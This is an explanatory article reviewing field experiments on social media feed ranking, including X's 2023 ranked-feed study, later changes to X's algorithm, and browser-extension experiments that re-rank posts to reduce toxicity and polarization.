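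Neither switch detectably changed partisanship or affective polarization. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to change. The result may also reflect who was measured. The index of partisanship and polarization covers only 3,337 people and seems to leave out most independents, since it includes just 1,059 of the 2,659 Republicans and independents. Opinions changed mainly in that combined group and hardly moved among Democrats, so the index is missing some of the people most likely to have changed. The sample is also too small to compare the parties reliably.

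Another weakness is that the researchers asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether the groups had agreed on these subjects at the start. In the table, the 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. This could be because everyone exposed to ranking had shifted to roughly the same views, or because those 626 people happened to be a little more liberal from the beginning. Controlling for party, earlier affective polarization and other characteristics left the results almost unchanged, which makes a chance difference an unlikely explanation. A repeat would be more reassuring, but nobody seems to have published one.

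### From the ranked feed to the follow list

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each of a person's two feeds, whichever one they were using. 784 people ran it at the start and 599 at the end. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to label the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
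| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. The largest political change was a 58% drop in posts from news outlets. The shift to the right was small by comparison, at two or three extra conservative posts per hundred, and the ranked feed added about as many posts from liberal activists as from conservative activists.

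People who switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but the researchers detected no change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Following an account also affects the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed these people would have seen was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never switched. The share from conservative activists was 6 points (28%) higher.

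The rise in posts is larger than the rise in followed accounts, which is plausible if activists post a lot. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and eight of them are conservative. She then follows four conservative activists who each post three times a day. Conservative accounts rise from 8% to 11.5% of the accounts she follows, but their posts rise from 8% to about 18% of her chronological feed.

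As a check, the researchers compared the same groups' chronological feeds before the experiment and found no difference. The later estimate is still rough, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. If a quarter of the 599 people who ran the extension at the end had started on the chronological feed, as in the whole sample, each group had only about 70 people.

The experiment is nevertheless some of the best evidence that a real recommender can change behaviour in a way that outlasts the recommendation. A user who follows a suggested account keeps getting its posts until she unfollows it, whereas someone who watches a suggested video may never see that channel again.

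Nature Asia goes further in its press release, stating that the effects persist after people return to a chronological feed. The experiment didn't test this directly for opinions, because the researchers never returned the people they had switched to the ranked feed to the chronological one and surveyed them again. They infer persistence partly from a different group, long-time users of the ranked feed, whose opinions and follow lists stayed much the same for seven weeks after they left it.

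### Other explanations for the asymmetry

Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning ranking off changed so little, both on X and in the Meta experiments, partly because people still follow the accounts they found through ranking when they switch to the chronological feed. The researchers add that leaving a platform removes those accounts too, and cite a finding from 2020 that quitting Facebook reduced people's reported net votes for Trump. That finding missed the study's preset threshold, so it adds only a little support.

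The feeds of people who switched off ranking fit this account fairly well. They saw many more posts from news outlets (up 0.50 SD for liberal outlets and 0.28 SD for conservative ones) and fewer from liberal activists, but about as much conservative content as before. Seeing more news didn't change their opinions. So seeing less news probably didn't change the opinions of people who switched ranking on, unless it has effects that seeing more news doesn't reverse.

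But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and used X more often and more for news. The researchers reweighted each set of participants to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed, and people who merely resembled its users didn't respond differently to the switch. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can account for traits the survey didn't measure. For example, someone who looks for a setting to turn off recommendations may like to be in control, and might also react more strongly to a feed full of posts from strangers.

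This objection doesn't undermine the measured effect of turning on the ranked feed, because the researchers randomised people who had all chosen the chronological one. But because of it, we can't safely assume that the other 76% once went through the same change. Since the ranked feed is the default, most of the chronological users had presumably used it before, so the experiment measured the effect of going back to it.

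Opinions could also last even if followed accounts don't reinforce them. Someone persuaded in June that immigration matters most may still think so in August, whatever her feed contains. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to let people use the ranked feed but prevent them from following new accounts.

More time on X could also be part of the cause. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which using social media more made people slightly more conservative, even though the researchers hadn't steered them towards political content. Ranking might therefore have an effect just by keeping people on the site. Gauthier and colleagues' results held when they controlled for how much participants used X, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the control is imperfect because the feed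 itself affects use.

Oddly, the people who changed their minds were Republicans and independents, although ranking changed the political slant of Democrats' feeds more. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages. Ranking also gave the biggest boost to activists from each group's own side, so Republicans and independents saw more of the conservative activists whom switchers went on to follow. Either way, counting the conservative posts in people's feeds would have been a poor way to predict who would be persuaded.

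### Compliance, dropouts and missing accounts

X didn't share any usage records, so the researchers mostly had to ask people whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had, always or most of the time. Among people who ran the browser extension, 89% were on their assigned feed when it checked. Participants had been paid to comply, so some may have exaggerated.

This matters less because the main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, not the one they said they used. If some people ignored their assignment, the two groups' experiences were more alike, which would normally make the measured effect too small. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for reported compliance and when they looked only at people whose feed the extension had confirmed.

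Participants who had to switch dropped out slightly more often (22.7%) than the rest (20.9%). The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how far the results could move if the extra dropouts had all been people with unusually high or low scores. They concluded that dropouts didn't explain the findings.

The account data have a larger gap. Only 2,387 people let the researchers see whom they followed, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. The researchers collected these lists only once, after the second survey, so they couldn't see how anyone's list had changed. They had to assume that random assignment had made the two groups' earlier lists similar and that people in both groups were equally willing to share their lists.

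### A new taste or a discovered one

Following a new account doesn't necessarily mean that a user's preferences have changed. A man who already shared an activist's views may have first come across her when the ranked feed showed him one of her posts. The researchers could have tested for a change in preferences by showing both groups the same list of unfamiliar accounts and asking which they would follow.

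The groups answered the same questions about Trump and Ukraine differently, which is evidence that attitudes changed. Discovery alone doesn't explain that difference. The man in the example might follow the activist because he already agrees with her about taxes, then pick up her view of the war. In that case, the recommender would have helped him find her, and his existing preference would have led to a new opinion.

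X could have produced this shift without aiming at politics. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention. The popularity of the posts in the ranked feed fits his explanation, as does the earlier analysis of Twitter data from February 2023, in which right-leaning accounts lost their advantage once the researchers controlled for agitating posts and for attention from Elon Musk. But because Musk owns X, that result also means the owner's influence can't be ruled out. Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, though their experiment couldn't show how.

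### What X has changed since 2023

The Pixel Envy blog post *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm* objects that the paper's title implies conclusions about X's current algorithm, but the experiment took place in 2023, a long time ago for an online platform. The objection is fair because X has since replaced most of the system.

In January 2026 the company released the code of a new version. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Musk had promised an update every month. The new version relies on a model based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In its notes to the code, xAI says it has removed most of the older rules of thumb and "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the inputs that engineers had defined by hand.

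This makes a political tilt harder to find in the code. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, notes that earlier versions of the code showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas the new model could have learned such preferences from data. The institute expects populist and right-wing posts to benefit because they attract so many reactions, but it has not measured this.

Measurements made after the experiment and before the new code suggest that the tilt lasted until at least November 2024. That month, Morosini and colleagues found that the ranked feed increased right-leaning content by more than 22% for their left-leaning AI agents. In the 2023 data, a post in the ranked feed was about 20% more likely to be conservative. The two teams classified posts differently, so the figures may be similar by coincidence.

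In July 2026, X boosted posts from users' mutuals, the people they follow who also follow them. This could weaken the feed's influence through the accounts people follow, because if mutuals' posts take up more of the feed, people will see fewer strangers they might follow. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that Bier, then head of product, said the algorithm had been missing data on which users follow each other and that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

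In October Musk announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. X had relied on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X hasn't explained how it will introduce the models or how much weight it will give them relative to those signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The models could make political posts more or less prominent.

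Even with a stable algorithm, seven weeks might be unrepresentative. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how engagement would change if a chronological feed showed people only those prominent accounts they had already retweeted. In its estimates, engagement fell on average but rose in about a third of the months. Gauthier and colleagues might therefore have found a different effect on engagement at another time. Their political results might also have been different, since they presumably depend on what people were arguing about during the experiment.

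The exact size of the effect, 0.12 SD, shouldn't be assumed to hold for X in 2026, still less for another platform. Even the direction may not hold in other countries. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, told Science Media Centre Spain that a similar shift outside the United States is only a hypothesis for now. Quattrociocchi added that ranking for engagement could favour other political sides elsewhere, depending on what local media and users supply. The effect that works through the accounts people follow is more likely to carry over, because it needs only a feed that shows strangers' posts and a way to follow those strangers. Facebook and Instagram have both, but nobody has published an experiment that switches ranking on for their users.

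Repeating the experiment on X would now be harder. Grok ranks the "Following" tab too unless the user asks for chronological order, and the app opens on "For You" even if the user last closed it on "Following", according to Social Media Today. NDTV reports that the chronological option is still available in a menu. Researchers recruiting people who already use it would probably find a smaller share than the 24% in 2023, and those people would have gone to more trouble to avoid ranking.

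## Experiments that re-rank people's feeds

The 2023 experiment on X could compare only the two feeds the company already offered. To test their own ranking, researchers generally need the platform's cooperation, which they rarely get, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Some now avoid needing that cooperation by changing the feed inside the participant's web browser.

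### How a browser extension changes a feed

A browser extension is a small program that can read and alter the web pages someone opens. When a participant visits X, the platform sends a batch of posts to her browser. The extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server. There, a language model or a smaller classifier scores each post on a trait such as hostility towards the opposing political party. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them as if X had ranked them that way.

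All this has to happen quickly. In the largest experiment of this kind, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), the server had half a second to re-rank up to 50 posts. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back in their original order after the same delay, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups. An extension can also record what people view, like and share. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, points out that this lets researchers check how much engagement a platform would lose with a new ranking.

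Browser extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. A participant may see the new ranking on her computer and the platform's own ranking on her phone, which probably makes the measured effects too small. Like the 2020 experiments, the method changes too few feeds to affect what creators post, and it misses most effects that pass through friends. An extension is also limited to the posts that the platform has already picked, unless the researchers collect others to add.

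### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether toxic posts increase engagement. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads. A browser extension recorded everyone's ordinary use for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Software estimated what share of people would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 30%, about 7% of the posts, comments and replies.

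Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that combined time, clicks, posts and ad views. On Facebook, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads. The average toxicity of what people wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

The extension hid posts that the platforms had picked for their engagement, so hiding any 7% of the feed might have reduced engagement somewhat. But this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to click through to the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked people how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. There were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no detectable difference.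 People may therefore click on hateful posts out of curiosity even when they would rather not have seen them.

This would help explain why engagement-based ranking favours toxic posts, since a model that predicts clicks and comments will score them higher. A company that hides toxic posts may also lose some of its users' time to rivals. People for whom the extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites, such as Reddit, where it hid nothing.

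### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked X feeds to test whether hostile political posts change how people feel about the other party. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

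A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had already turned social scientists' measures of such attitudes into goals for a ranking system.

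The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. Their feeds stayed the same for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added hostile posts to another group's feeds. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
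|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, relative to control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Both confidence intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero, so neither result would be convincing alone. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and the answers participants gave within the feed showed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of change in American affective polarization. 74% of participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they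 gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. Based on these averages, one group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only about four more. A few hostile posts may have most of the effect that many would. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that seeing four more had only a quarter of the effect of seeing 15 fewer.

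The 2020 experiments on Facebook may have found no such effect because they changed feeds less directly. The chronological feed, for example, reduced incivility but added political content. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts, and they chose people who saw a lot of political content. About a third of their participants' feeds was political, far more than the median Facebook user saw in 2020.

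The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth remained, but that survey came only a day after the experiment. In the 2024 version of the paper, the effects on engagement were too small to distinguish from chance. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, which fits the earlier experiment on toxic posts.

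### Five rankings on three platforms

For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political groups. Expert judges helped choose three, and the organisers added two of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people divided between a control group and five treatment groups.

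Several of the entries are forms of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts likely to appeal to people on opposing sides or help them understand each other:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down those that contained insults, threats, scaremongering or moral outrage.
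- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The ranking that combined bridging and toxicity used this formula:

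score = B − ½M − ½T

B is the average of six good qualities, M is the average for manipulative language such as scaremongering, and T is the average for toxic language such as insults. A calm post might score 0.6 on B, 0.1 on M and 0 on T, while a moving but furious one scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. *Uprank Bridging* uses only B, so it ranks the furious post first. Subtracting half of M and half of T as penalties gives the calm post 0.55 and the furious one 0.2.

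*Diverse Approval* used a language model to rate each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and took the lower rating as the post's score. A post rated 3 for both parties therefore ranked above one rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans, even though the second post had a higher average. The researchers didn't systematically check these ratings against real people's opinions.

In the results below, a dagger marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative number for experiences means people reported worse experiences.

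| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
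| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† |

Time spent fell by about 20 seconds a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 seconds on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by about 20 seconds on X (about 11%). The percentages are this large because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers. Stray and colleagues take the rise on X as evidence that a healthier feed doesn't always reduce engagement.

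The experience index was based on whether people said they had recently had a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. News can be depressing, and people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. *Add News* didn't detectably improve people's knowledge of the news. None of the five rankings had a detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

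### Dropouts and pooling

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. The early dropouts can't have biased the comparison, because everyone kept their ordinary feed for at least the first 14 days. Later dropouts could have, even though the treatment and control groups completed the surveys at almost the same rate, because different kinds of people may have left each group. For example, if extra news drove away people who hate politics, those who stayed might respond differently from the control group. The researchers compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removes lasting differences between people but not differences in how they respond.

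Stray and colleagues registered their plan to pool the five treatments before seeing the results. Pooling makes a small effect easier to detect, but no platform could adopt the average of five rankings. Only two of the five detectably reduced polarization on their own. All five estimates point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be because they share a control group. If that group happened to become more polarized, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarization.

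The experiment also had ten primary outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The evidence that people had worse experiences is stronger than the evidence that they became less polarized, because the decline in experiences is over three times its standard error, while the pooled fall in polarization is a little over twice its standard error.

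The pooled figures for time are puzzling because they are almost identical to the combined figures for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankings alone. The pooled estimate for X is a rise of 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five separate estimates is a rise of 0.13. The claim that prosocial ranking increases time on X is better supported for particular rankings than for the five as a group.

### Whether small effects matter

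In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, though this result alone narrowly misses statistical significance. About half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but the 2.1 points measure only the change in feelings towards the other party.

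They also note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. At the trend of 0.021 SD a year mentioned earlier, the fall in the full index would undo just over one year. That fall is also well below the 0.1 SD that the 2020 experiments could reliably rule out, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

A change of 0.03 SD is imperceptible to an individual, but across 200 million people it could matter at the extremes. If hostility follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.03 SD, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average drops from 2.3% to 2.1%, or by about 300,000 people. But the experiment doesn't show that the most hostile people respond as much as everyone else.

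Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could keep such a ranking running indefinitely and apply it to phones, where the effect might be larger. They also expect creators to write more constructive posts if those posts reach more people. That seems plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers reward. Clickbait writers adapted to each new measure, and feigning compassion may be as easy as writing an exciting headline.

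### Chosen values and platform layouts

Users could instead decide what a ranking should favour. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system in which a language model scores each post for the 19 basic values in Schwartz's scheme. Users set how much they want to see of each value, and the system reorders their X feeds to match. The new order had almost no relationship to the old one. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation was 0.06, so any two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time. The experiments tested whether people could recognise their chosen feeds, so they don't show how anyone would feel or behave after a month of using one.

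A ranking that works on one platform may also fail on another. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues explored this with simulated users in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026). They combined four platform layouts with either a chronological feed or one that puts the most popular messages first. On the Reddit-like layout, messages pass through separate communities, while on the TikTok-like one, any message can reach anyone. The table shows the average quality of the messages users saw, on a scale from −1 to 1.

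| Layout | Chronological | By popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook-like | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like | 0.38 | 0.03 |

On the TikTok-like layout, a few early messages collected likes and then stayed at the top for everyone. Their quality depended on luck, and the average ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across ten runs. Chance had a similar effect in the Music Lab experiments.

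Saeed and colleagues conclude that layout matters more than ranking. But their popularity ranking isn't personalised, whereas the real TikTok chooses videos for each viewer, which should spread attention more widely. On the Reddit-like layout, fewer than 1% of messages reached any reader under either rule, so the ranking had little chance to make a difference.

### What justifies a ranking designed to change attitudes

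A platform that adopted one of the depolarizing rankings would deliberately try to change how its users feel about each other. Critics object to engagement-based ranking partly because it may change those feelings by accident. The depolarizing rankings' designers reply first that no ranking is neutral. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ranking by engagement already favours values such as enjoyment and novelty, even if a company never chose them.

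This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present feed leaves people alone, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative. Stray and colleagues defend theirs by its purpose, which is to make political conflict less destructive, not to end it or make people agree. Piccardi's team found no detectable difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans. Chenyan Jia, a member of that team, told Northeastern Global News that they had reordered posts without removing any because they were wary of censorship.

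Demoting a post can have almost the same effect as removing it. In that experiment, demotion cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%. A ranking can also affect both parties equally and still be unfair, because hostility is sometimes deserved. If a party's leaders tried to overturn an election, many posts condemning them would express hostility and oppose cooperation. Demoting those posts might make voters feel warmer towards the party by hiding a good reason to think less of it. A platform owner or government with worse aims could also use the same software, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

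In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. This raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the researchers suspect that people had lost touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about.

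The result needs repeating because it is more than twice the size of the improvement in mood that people reported after leaving Facebook in 2020. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down had no detectable effect on well-being, and in Piccardi's experiment, people felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts. But moving a post down is milder than hiding it, and none of these findings supports the assumption that a cleaner feed must be better for the person reading it.

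Participants in all these experiments had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Most users of a platform would not have agreed to such changes, and many wouldn't notice them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them. Value controls would also give people a choice. But when researchers re-ranked collected tweets by what users said they wanted, the political posts in the new ranking were closer to the users' own views, so giving people a choice may not reduce polarization. Many people would keep the company's default anyway. A company could at least explain what its default is meant to change and, after a few weeks, ask people whether they want to keep it.
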